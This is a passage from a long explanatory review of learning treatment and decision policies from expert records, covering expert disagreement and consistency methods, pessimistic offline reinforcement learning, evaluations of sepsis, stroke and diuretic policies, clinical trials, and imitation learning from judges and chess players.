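3. Train a second model to predict which kinds of cases those experts treat unusually often, and keep the fraction β with the highest predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within the new region until it stops changing.

The method doesn't require every expert to see every kind of case. If two judges hear only felonies and two others hear only misdemeanours, it can still find disagreement within each pair.

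To test the search on data where they knew the right answer, the researchers simulated new decision-makers using 4,550 cases in which 87 online participants had predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. When the charge was drug possession, half of the simulated decision-makers predicted reoffending 87% of the time and the other half 60%. The search identified the region accurately even with 87 decision-makers, while some methods that modelled each decision-maker separately got much worse as the number of decision-makers grew.

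They then applied it to the first drug that 3,576 patients received for type 2 diabetes, with 176 group practices as the decision-makers. The usual recommendation is metformin. Practices differed most over two kinds of patients. The first had reduced kidney function, a traditional reason to avoid metformin, but guidance for the more severe cases was lacking. The second had no obvious reason to avoid metformin, yet some doctors prescribed it to only 78% of them on average. Practices can therefore disagree whether or not a patient has a recognised reason to avoid the drug.

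The search can also find disagreement that isn't there. With about 20 patients per practice, some practices will seem to favor a drug by chance. On patients held back for testing, the diabetes region scored 0.092, but random regions of the same size averaged 0.051. Lim and colleagues therefore shuffle the experts' names and rerun the search to see what scores chance produces. Shuffling doesn't help if the first model leaves out something important. Metformin became more popular over the decade, so if the model omits the treatment date, a practice that saw most of its patients early could seem to avoid the drug. The researchers recommend treating any region the search finds as a hypothesis to check in independent data.

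A low score doesn't establish agreement. If every doctor decided by tossing a coin, they would all have the same treatment rate and the score would be zero, even though the log would contain plenty of patients under each option. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) look for agreement directly. They train a model to predict decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability above 95%. That high probability might come from a single expert's decisions, such as those of a hotline worker who takes all the calls of one kind on the night shift. So they calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They keep a case if many experts influence the prediction and nearly all push it the same way, or if no expert has a noticeable influence.

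This method finds agreement only when it depends on recorded facts. The ward's real log does not record patients' need, so every patient appears to have a 50% chance of treatment, and the method would find no agreement.

### Why everyone might do the same thing

Experts may agree because they know something, but they may also share an unquestioned habit, follow a rule, or lack the means to do anything else. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, mention New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Judges who jail all of them are obeying the law and may disagree about whether a particular defendant would return for trial. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child-abuse hotline had enough staff to investigate only about 40% of calls, so workers there might all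 turn away a kind of call that they would all investigate if they had more colleagues.

Two invented drugs show why the log isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Every doctor withholds the first from patients with failing kidneys because it would poison many of them. Every doctor gives the second for a certain infection, although a newer drug works better. Suppose each log contains 1,000 patients with the same record who all got the usual decision, and 800 of them recovered. If doctors had given the poisonous drug to the first group, only 500 would have recovered, and if they had given the newer drug to the second group, 900 would have. Neither of those numbers would appear in the logs, which are identical apart from the names of the diseases and drugs.

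Outcomes can appear to confirm a shared mistake. If doctors believe a certain kind of coma patient can't recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then looks like evidence that they were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such self-fulfilling prophecies affect recorded outcomes as well as experts' decisions, so training a model on outcomes alone doesn't avoid them.

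### Filling in the missing outcomes

The 2018 paper treats agreement among hotline workers as evidence of the outcomes nobody observed. When workers turn away a call, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to the child's removal from home. If a model estimates that calls like it have less than a 5% chance of being investigated, the method fills in the missing outcome as "no removal", which is what the workers' decision implies. The analyst then trains a risk model on the observed and filled-in outcomes.

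On the county's real data, this made little difference, because few calls were such clear cases for turning away. It helped a great deal on partly simulated data in which the workers were always right about such calls. A model trained only on investigated calls ranked uninvestigated calls badly, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. But the researchers built the workers' accuracy into that simulation, so it can't show whether real workers are as reliable.

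The 2021 version also replaces some known outcomes with the workers' decisions. The county's own model predicted removal from home within two years, but a child can be at risk without needing to be removed. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore trained their model on the workers' decision where the workers agreed, and on the outcome elsewhere. In data on 46,544 calls, the new model was better at identifying investigated cases in which social workers confirmed the allegations or offered the family services, and about as good at predicting removal. This is good evidence that the workers' shared judgment contained information that the removal records lacked. However, the test covers only investigated calls, so it can't show whether workers were right about the calls they all turned away.

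Simulations with emergency-room records show when the method fails. Twenty invented experts decided which patients needed priority, and a model trained only on hospital admissions ranked a patient who needed it above one who didn't 79.5% of the time. The researchers then made the experts biased against women:

| Bias among the experts | Correct rankings after learning from agreement |
|---|---|
| Half of them turn away every woman | 81.6% |
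| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 80.7% |
| All of them turn away every woman | 60.2% |

In the first two cases, decisions about women varied enough to fall outside the zone of agreement, so the model learned from their outcomes instead. In the third, the experts all agreed, so the model learned their bias. The method filters out an error only when some of the experts don't make it.

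De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much learning from agreement changes the rates at which the model selects different groups. In the third case, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in other simulations with biased experts. The check is useful when a shared error affects one recognisable group, but it would not detect the error of giving everyone with an infection an outdated drug.

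For the two invented drugs, the method would assume that patients do worse under the decision nobody made. That is correct for the poisonous drug and wrong for the newer antibiotic. The training data would then mix these assumed outcomes with real ones, so anyone who reuses the data needs to know which are which.

### Doing what most experts do

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* builds a policy from doctors' k most common decisions, which requires no claim about the missing outcomes. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the record, sorts patients into groups. With k = 1, everyone in a group gets the group's most common treatment. With a larger k, the policy can choose among the k most common treatments in their usual proportions, or pick the one with the best average outcome.

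The researchers tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. The arthritis score is 10 minus a measure of disease activity, so higher is better. For sepsis, each survivor counts as 100 and each death as −100. The estimates are averages over 50 random splits of the data:

| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample size | Sepsis score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
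| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, in usual proportions | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Taken literally, the last row means that 99% of sepsis patients would survive if doctors chose their drugs at random, compared with 86% now. Such an absurd estimate can arise because the effective sample size is only 1.6, and the high scores in the two rows above it are based on nearly as little data.

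The estimates for the most common arthritis treatment have far more support. They suggest that giving it to everyone would lower disease activity by 1.8 points on average. For sepsis, estimates for the same policy varied so much between data splits that they overlapped with those for current practice. Even the arthritis result depends on the record containing every reason for the doctors' choices. Doctors who departed from the usual treatment may have made worse decisions, or they may have departed from it because their patients were unusually difficult to treat.

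Where all doctors agree, this kind of policy copies them. Whatever the value of k, it withholds the poisonous drug and continues to give the outdated one, because an option that no doctor chose can't be among the most common. Its results in these cases should match current practice, so any estimated gain has to come from cases where doctors disagreed. A developer could reasonably claim that the policy improves on current practice in those cases and matches it in the rest.

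### Penalising decisions that few experts tried

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed log, can favour decisions that are rare in the log. Suppose 280 of 400 patients recovered on drug P and 4 of 5 recovered on drug Q. An algorithm that compares average recovery rates would choose Q, because its rate is 80% and P's is 70%. But the 95% confidence intervals are about 65% to 74% for P and 28% to 99% for Q. A pessimistic algorithm compares the lower limits of these intervals and chooses P.

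Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain what this guarantees. Let R(a) be the true recovery rate with drug a, and L(a) the lower limit of its interval. The chosen drug â has the highest lower limit, so if every interval contains the true rate, R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a) for any other drug a. Therefore

R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − L(a).

The drug the algorithm chooses can be worse than another drug by at most the gap between that other drug's true rate and its lower limit. If P's true rate is 70%, the choice is at most five points worse than P. If Q's true rate is 95%, the choice could be as much as 67 points worse than Q, so the guarantee is of little use in that case.

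The same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions. For each policy, let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy would produce a combination of situation and decision and how often that combination occurs in the log. The possible error in the policy's estimated value grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded decisions. A policy with C = 10 therefore needs ten times as much data as one with C = 1 for the same precision, and C is infinite if the policy makes a decision that the log never contains. An algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest estimated value needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, while a pessimistic algorithm can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly.

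*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in a standard linear model, no algorithm can do much better than its pessimistic one with the same data, and calls the resulting policy a "best effort". That policy may still be far from the best one possible, because the best one may depend on a treatment that nobody tried.

If the data recorded each patient's need, a pessimistic algorithm would do well on the ward. With unlimited data, it would treat the neediest 20 patients in each hundred, because 60% of them recover with treatment and the lower limit on their recovery rate without it is zero. It would leave the least needy 20 untreated for the same kind of reason. Both decisions are correct, but only because the clinicians were right. The algorithm would follow the clinicians even if they were wrong, so it would avoid the poisonous drug but also keep the outdated one.

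The algorithm may not avoid even the poisonous drug, depending on how it estimates outcomes. Jiang and Xie note that a linear model can cover a policy without examples of each combination of situation and decision. Suppose many patients with healthy kidneys did well on the drug, and the model assumes that kidney function doesn't change its effect. The algorithm could then calculate a narrow and favourable interval for patients with failing kidneys, and recommend a drug that would poison them. The intervals also allow only for chance, not for hidden information.

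### Giving the choice back to a person

A system can also leave the decision open by recommending a set of treatments instead of one, as *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The paper's main rule finds the treatment with the highest lower limit, as the pessimistic algorithm does, and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high. If the earlier example included a drug S, on which 200 of 400 patients recovered, its interval would be 45% to 55%. The rule would drop S, because its upper limit is below P's lower limit of 65%. It would keep both P and Q, since Q might be better. If the intervals are valid, the set contains a best treatment with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%.

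In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for some patients. One version of the rule recommended exactly those two to 81% of such patients, which a policy that names a single treatment cannot do. With a different method of calculating intervals, the figure was 31%, and the average recommended set contained 2.6 treatments. The study's preferred policy for advising on blood transfusion, trained on 32,480 accident records, left the decision to the doctor for 15% of new patients, and its estimated results were close to the doctors' own.

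These methods assume positivity, so they have no guarantee for a treatment that nobody received. If an analyst gave such a treatment a range of 0% to 100%, the rule would always keep it. The set for patients with failing kidneys would then include the poisonous drug, and a doctor would have to recognise the danger. The set for the infection would include the newer antibiotic, so a doctor would at least see that alternative.

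The doctor then decides whether the patient gets the newer drug. One of the researchers' ways to evaluate a set assumes that doctors will choose from it in the same proportions as before. Under that assumption, a drug that nobody has prescribed has no chance of being chosen, so adding it to the set does not change the result of the evaluation.

Deferral is the simplest kind of set-valued policy, because the system either names one treatment or leaves all of them open. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a version that defers where experts agree and specialises in the remaining cases. Gao and Yin's method instead defers where experts may be using hidden information. It also accounts for the cost of the expert's time and can send a case to the expert most likely to handle it well. If everyone with a given record has always received the same treatment, an automated policy that gives that treatment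 matches the experts' past results without the cost of their time, so deferring has no benefit under Gao and Yin's method.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' system would send the same patients' cases to an expert, who would probably decide as experts always have. Doing so protects patients with failing kidneys, and may be safer than automation if a new patient is unusual in a way the record doesn't show. Expert review helps patients with the infection only if the expert has learned about the newer drug outside the log.

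## Have policies learned from hospital records been shown to work?

Developers have used offline reinforcement learning to propose treatment policies for sepsis, stroke, diabetes and many other conditions. Most of the evidence that these policies would help patients comes from the same kind of records the policies learned from. In a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) finds many learned policies but few studies of what happens when clinicians use one.

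### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, published in 2018 by Matthieu Komorowski and co-authors, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the developers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour periods and sorted the periods into 750 states, each a cluster of patients with similar measurements. They used the records to estimate how often each combination of doses led from one state to another, and eventually to death or survival. They worked backwards from those outcomes to find the best doses for each state.

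The 2018 paper estimated that more patients would survive under this policy than under their doctors. It used weighted importance sampling, a form of importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights. The policy gave more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors did. The method does not account for who made each decision, so it needs a complete log.

In 2019, Jeter and co-authors applied the same kind of estimate to a policy of never giving either treatment, and the policy scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for this policy uses only the patients who received neither treatment, and these are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommends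 more vasopressor than doctors give.

The explanation of the no-treatment result is correct, but the defence of the AI Clinician is weaker, because this kind of estimate favours short stays whether a policy gives more of a drug or less. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found this with a similar policy. But Jeter and co-authors built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so their results don't show how wrong the original estimate was.

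Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patient histories, in which 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so this tests the model only where it had plenty of data. As a second check, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended doses more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen them at most one time in 20. A patient whose treatment matches the policy on one such decision gets a weight of at least 20, and on two, at least 400.

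The recommendations may also depend on arbitrary choices in how analysts define the states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only about 26% of the time.

Another argument for a learned policy, that patients do best when their doctors happen to follow it, is unreliable. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was lowest when the actual dose was close to the one their policy recommended, but they found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses that survivors received.

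Researchers still report comparisons of this kind. In October 2026, a team from Seoul and several American hospitals published VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. After weighting, patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean group of 283 and 3.1 more in an American group of 1,011. The blog post *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that nobody had assigned these patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. Doctors may find the recommended settings easier to use in patients who are already recovering.

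Komorowski and his co-authors never presented the AI Clinician as ready for use, and they called for prospective tests, which follow new patients instead of using old records. Later studies have tested parts of the system. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed it against four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how its advice affects doctors' prescribing. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined mannequins in a simulation suite and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. Such studies can reveal dangerous advice and show whether doctors resist it, but they can't show whether the system's advice saves lives.

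### When random doses outscore doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined how much the apparent success of such policies depends on how they are evaluated. Using sepsis records prepared much like the AI Clinician's, they compared ten policies. Four came from reinforcement learning, one imitated doctors, and five were simple rules, such as giving random doses. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering every combination of policy with nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, each repeated five times.

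One of their rewards used an early-warning score that doctors calculate from vital signs. The policy lost up to one point in each period, depending on how unwell the patient was, and another point if the patient died. Under the doctors' actual decisions, the average total was −4.39. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, averaged over resampled data | Doubly robust estimate |
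|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −5.41 | −1.54 |

The last four rows show the learned policies. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors and three of the four learned policies. The doubly robust method, which combines importance weights with a fitted model of outcomes, gave all these policies far higher scores than the doctors, with maximum doses for everyone in second place. A method that makes these mistakes can't provide good evidence for a learned policy. The deep Q-network had the best score in every column, but it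 agreed with doctors much less often than the imitation model.

Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model that estimates how likely doctors were to make each decision. Importance weights are largest when this probability is small, which is also when the model made its largest errors. If doctors choose a dose 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the patient's weight doubles. After five such errors in a row, it is 32 times too large.

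When the reward depended only on survival, however, the learned policies generally beat the simple rules. Conservative Q-learning also beat the imitation model on nearly every measure among patients whose risk was falling quickly but unevenly. But the best algorithm changed with the reward, and when the reward was based on organ failure, the imitation model won more comparisons than any of the learned policies. Researchers who each tried only one reward and one method of evaluation could therefore have disagreed about which policy was best.

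### A gain that came from the reward

A better evaluation method may not be enough if the reward is misleading. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients treated at 20 South Korean hospitals since 2018. The policy chose among six treatments at two points, soon after the stroke and at discharge. Prescriptions for the same type of stroke varied widely between hospitals, so there seemed to be room for improvement.

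Importance weighting was useless because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict a patient's future reward if a given policy makes all the remaining decisions. This is more cautious than using the learning algorithm's own predictions, in which the gain was 5 to 131 times higher.

With a standard reward, the policy appeared to improve on the doctors by 0.0069. Adding a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours raised the apparent improvement to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard check for hidden confounding was also reassuring, suggesting that a hidden factor would need to be associated with both treatment and outcome by a risk ratio of about 18 to explain the result. However, the study's conversion to risk ratios was an unusual approximation.

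The standard reward was mainly the patient's disability after three months, on a scale from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, divided by −6. Disability depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Suppose patients with a certain mild stroke usually end up at 1, and those with a certain severe stroke at 4. A patient with the mild stroke who ends up at 1 has done as well as expected, and a patient with the severe stroke who ends up at 3 has done better than expected. But the reward is −0.17 for the first patient and −0.50 for the second.

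Doctors give different drugs to patients with mild and severe strokes. Unless the fitted model perfectly separates the effects of severity from those of treatment, it will overestimate the benefit of the drugs used in mild cases, because those patients tend to recover well anyway. A policy that recommends these drugs more often will then look better than the doctors. The penalty for early worsening can add to the error because it is also related to stroke severity.

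Rhee therefore trained another model to predict each patient's disability from facts that did not include treatment, and based the reward on how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. In the example, the mild patient now gets a reward of zero and the severe patient +0.17. The penalty can be adjusted in the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted risk of early worsening. The results were as follows:

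| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Disability compared with prediction, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability compared with prediction, original penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and early worsening both compared with prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
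| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Disability at one year compared with prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

The one-year results come from 35,744 patients. In both periods, the clear gain disappeared once the reward no longer reflected how ill patients initially were.

If the original evaluation had fully accounted for severity, the adjustment should have made little difference. A prediction based only on a patient's initial condition is the same whatever treatment follows, so subtracting it doesn't change the difference in value between two policies. The fall in the estimate therefore suggests that much of the gain reflected severity. It doesn't prove this, because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the adjusted reward also left out separate terms for death and near-complete recovery. The estimates are also unstable. With the original penalty, adjusting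 only the disability part made the learned policy look significantly worse than the doctors.

Even the original gains were small. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point per patient. The adjustment might also have removed some real benefit, but at most 27% by the study's conservative estimate, which would still leave a gain of only about 0.0045.

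The study covered five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. With a common reward, none of the five showed a gain over doctors, and the study applied the full set of adjustments only to conservative Q-learning. The problem was also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because 98.3% of the recorded features stayed the same between the two decisions. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, were already receiving the recommended type of drug, so the policy had little to improve for them. The result is strong evidence against this particular gain, but it doesn't show that learned policies fail in general.

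The main analysis pooled all the doctors, but Rhee also tried to use differences between hospitals. For 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation, the instrument was how often their hospital prescribed anticoagulants, the usual drugs for this condition. This rate strongly predicted treatment, but 10 of 28 checks found significant imbalances between the patients, when chance alone would produce one or two. Rhee describes this as a failure of exclusion, though imbalance between patients is more direct evidence against independence. Either way, the differences in hospitals' prescribing rates could not be treated as random assignment.

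### Two states out of sixty

A policy that rarely departs from what doctors do had a more favourable result. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied loop diuretics, drugs that help the body get rid of excess fluid. Doctors often disagree about when to start and stop them. The data covered 36,570 Michigan hospital stays by patients who needed extra oxygen on their first day. The researchers trained a policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 to decide each morning whether to give a diuretic, and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

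The 243 features of each patient's condition were condensed into 60 states. By the model's estimate, the decision made little difference to survival in 36 of these, so the policy left it to the clinician. In another 22, the policy recommended what most clinicians did. In the remaining two, it went against the majority by always recommending a diuretic, which clinicians gave 34% and 35% of the time.

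Among the 2,152 test stays that included either of these two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.8), with an effective sample size of about 550. Across all test stays, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with an interval that just included no change, and the effective sample size was nearly half the number of stays. The effective sample sizes were this large because the policy stayed close to clinicians' practice. When the researchers removed the rule about leaving decisions to clinicians, no policy reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation data.

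This is much better statistical support than the sepsis and stroke policies had, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden information. The study pooled clinicians within each state instead of comparing one clinician's patients with another's, so its estimate assumes that patients who received a diuretic were otherwise like those in the same state who didn't. Patients in the two unusual states were somewhat older and had mild kidney problems, which may explain why many doctors hesitated. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, those patients would have done better even without it.

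By a rough calculation, if the drug had no effect, selection through hidden differences would have to make the untreated patients about twice as likely to die as the treated ones. The calculation treats each stay as a single decision and supposes that 35% of patients got the drug and 2.2% of those treated died, while 3.8% of all the patients died. About 4.7% of the untreated patients must then have died. That is a large difference for patients in the same state, but it can't be ruled out when only 60 states describe everyone. The real estimate is also harder to interpret, because it reflects all the policy's decisions during those stays, including those in the other states.

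An analyst could test the policy better if the hospital assigned doctors by rota and recorded who made each decision. The analyst could then compare patients in these two states whose doctors differ in how readily they give diuretics.

### Tests on patients

Insulin dosing is easier to start with than sepsis because doctors measure blood sugar several times a day and don't have to wait months to learn whether a decision helped. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained a policy on 5,228 patients. Its reward, again estimated from records, was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians' in the main test group but only 0.39 points higher in an outside group.

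*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) includes a trial in which a different learned policy guided insulin doses for 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. This is encouraging evidence that doctors can use the system, at least with close attention. But the trial had no control group, so it can't show how much blood sugar would have fallen under ordinary hospital care.

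Random assignment provides that comparison. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) describes a trial in which half of the patients were to receive insulin doses from an AI system and half from physicians. The researchers randomised patients separately within each hospital and level of long-term blood sugar control. Such a trial compares two complete ways of choosing doses, regardless of how the developers trained the system.

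*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment for sepsis is still retrospective. One trial, PRECISE, aims to test a simpler learned rule that uses vital signs to identify patients who may do better with a fluid other than saline. *Development to implementation to evaluation* explains that the trial randomly assigns eligible patients to usual care or to an alert that prompts their clinician to switch from saline to the other fluid. Because clinicians can ignore the alert, the trial directly measures the effect of the alert, not of the fluid. The alert could also serve as an instrument for estimating the fluid's effect, like the letters to doctors in the influenza trial.

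Prospective trials can also reveal problems that don't show up in records. The AI Clinician's developers grouped their data into four-hour periods, but doctors make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to test policies trained on fixed periods. These policies performed badly when the timing became unpredictable, and a standard evaluation on records grouped in the same way could not detect the problem.

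A policy's effect also depends on which recommendations doctors accept. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases, where uncertainty makes doctors' practice vary most. The researchers then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Evaluating the recommendations alone would therefore have underestimated how well these physicians did with the system's help, although they were deciding on test cases rather than treating their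 own patients.

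## What does a model that imitates many experts learn?

Most of the learned hospital policies aimed to do better than doctors. A simpler way to use an expert log is imitation learning, which trains a model to decide as the experts did. In its basic form, behavioural cloning, the model learns to predict the expert's decision from the record. This needs no outcomes or reward, so a badly chosen reward can't distort what the model learns as one did in the stroke study.

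The model also doesn't learn whether the experts' decisions help. Imitation estimates P(D = 1 | X), the chance that a patient with record X gets treatment, not E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average difference treatment makes to the outcome for such patients. If doctors give a drug to 95% of patients with some infection, a perfect imitator will too, whether the drug cures them or doctors prescribe it only out of habit.

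### Copying a treatment rate

All the patients' records on the hypothetical ward look alike, and the clinicians treat half of the patients. The most accurate imitator therefore treats each patient with probability 50%. If everyone got treatment, 73% would recover, and if no one did, 61% would, so 67% recover under the imitator. Every clinician it learned from does better, with 69% of A's patients recovering and 75% of B's and C's. The imitator treats the same share of patients as the clinicians do on average, but it picks them at random, while the clinicians pick the neediest. More records wouldn't help, because the imitator already has the right probability.

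The loss has a simple formula. Among patients with the same record, let d be a patient's chance of treatment given everything the experts can see, and let τ be the effect of treatment on that patient. The experts add the average of d × τ to the recovery rate without treatment. The imitator adds only the average of d times the average of τ, so

experts' recovery rate − imitator's recovery rate = Cov(d, τ).

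On the ward, this is 12 − 0.5 × 12 = 6 points, the gap between the clinicians' combined 73% and the imitator's 67%. The covariance is positive when experts use hidden information to treat the patients who benefit most. It is zero when their departures from the usual decision are unrelated to benefit, and the imitator then does as well as they do on average. It is negative when unrecorded impressions mislead the experts, and the imitator then does better than they do.

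A model that imitates a whole log, including what happens after each decision, can also treat its own decisions as evidence of a patient's need, as if a clinician had made them. In the ward's log, 68% of treated patients and 78% of untreated patients recover. The model would predict the same rates after its own decisions, but if it picks patients at random, the true rates are 73% with treatment and 61% without. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, list such "causal delusions" among the known causes of failure in imitation learning.

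### A model of the judges

The New York bail study found the opposite of the ward result. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, without giving it data on who later returned to court. They then repeated their comparison with the stricter judges. This time, they simulated jailing the defendants whom lenient judges had released, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail.

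The model of the judges would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4% with as many extra detentions as the second most lenient fifth of judges, who reduced them by 9.9%. It could have matched their reduction by jailing 4.7 percentage points more defendants, rather than the 6.6 points more that they jailed. It achieved about half the improvement that came from ranking defendants by predicted risk, even though it had learned only from the judges' decisions.

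The judges had seen everything in the courtroom, while the model had only the case file. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever made judges depart from the predicted decision, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise. The model might instead have done better because it combined many judges, and a group can be wiser than its members. To test this, the researchers trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also made better decisions than the judges had.

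The same judge releases more people in some courthouses and months than in others, which allowed a further check. If judges released more people when they could see the defendants were safe, those defendants should have failed to appear less often than their records predicted. The researchers found no such pattern.

The model of the judges did more than copy them, because it jailed defendants in strict order of the predicted probability that a judge would jail them. If the judges' departures from those predictions were pure noise, the model's advantage would come entirely from its consistency, because by the covariance formula, jailing each defendant at random with the predicted probability would do exactly as well as the judges did.

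The finding is an average over judges and concerns only missed court dates. Some judges may make good use of what they see in court. In the later mid-Atlantic study, about a tenth of judges appeared to do so when they overruled the algorithm. Others may use what they see for aims other than preventing missed court dates.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Language models also begin by imitating, in their case text written by very many people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* when such a model can do better than everyone who produced its training data. The answer depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses among answers in the proportions it has learned. Near zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

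A model sampled at temperature 1 provably can't beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have handled any given case, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. The proof assumes that the model has all the information the experts have. The ward's imitator lacks some of that information, so it does even worse than the average.

A model that always picks the experts' most common choice can do much better than one that copies how often they make each choice. Suppose doctors choose the right drug for some kind of patient 70% of the time, and their mistakes are random. A model that copies their proportions is right 70% of the time, while one that always picks the most common drug is right every time. But if 60% of doctors choose the wrong drug because they share the same mistaken belief, the model that picks the most common drug is wrong for every patient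 of this kind.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on human games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of roughly 1500, well above anyone in their data.

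Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% for the model trained on the weakest players. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if different players make different blunders and a vote removes them.

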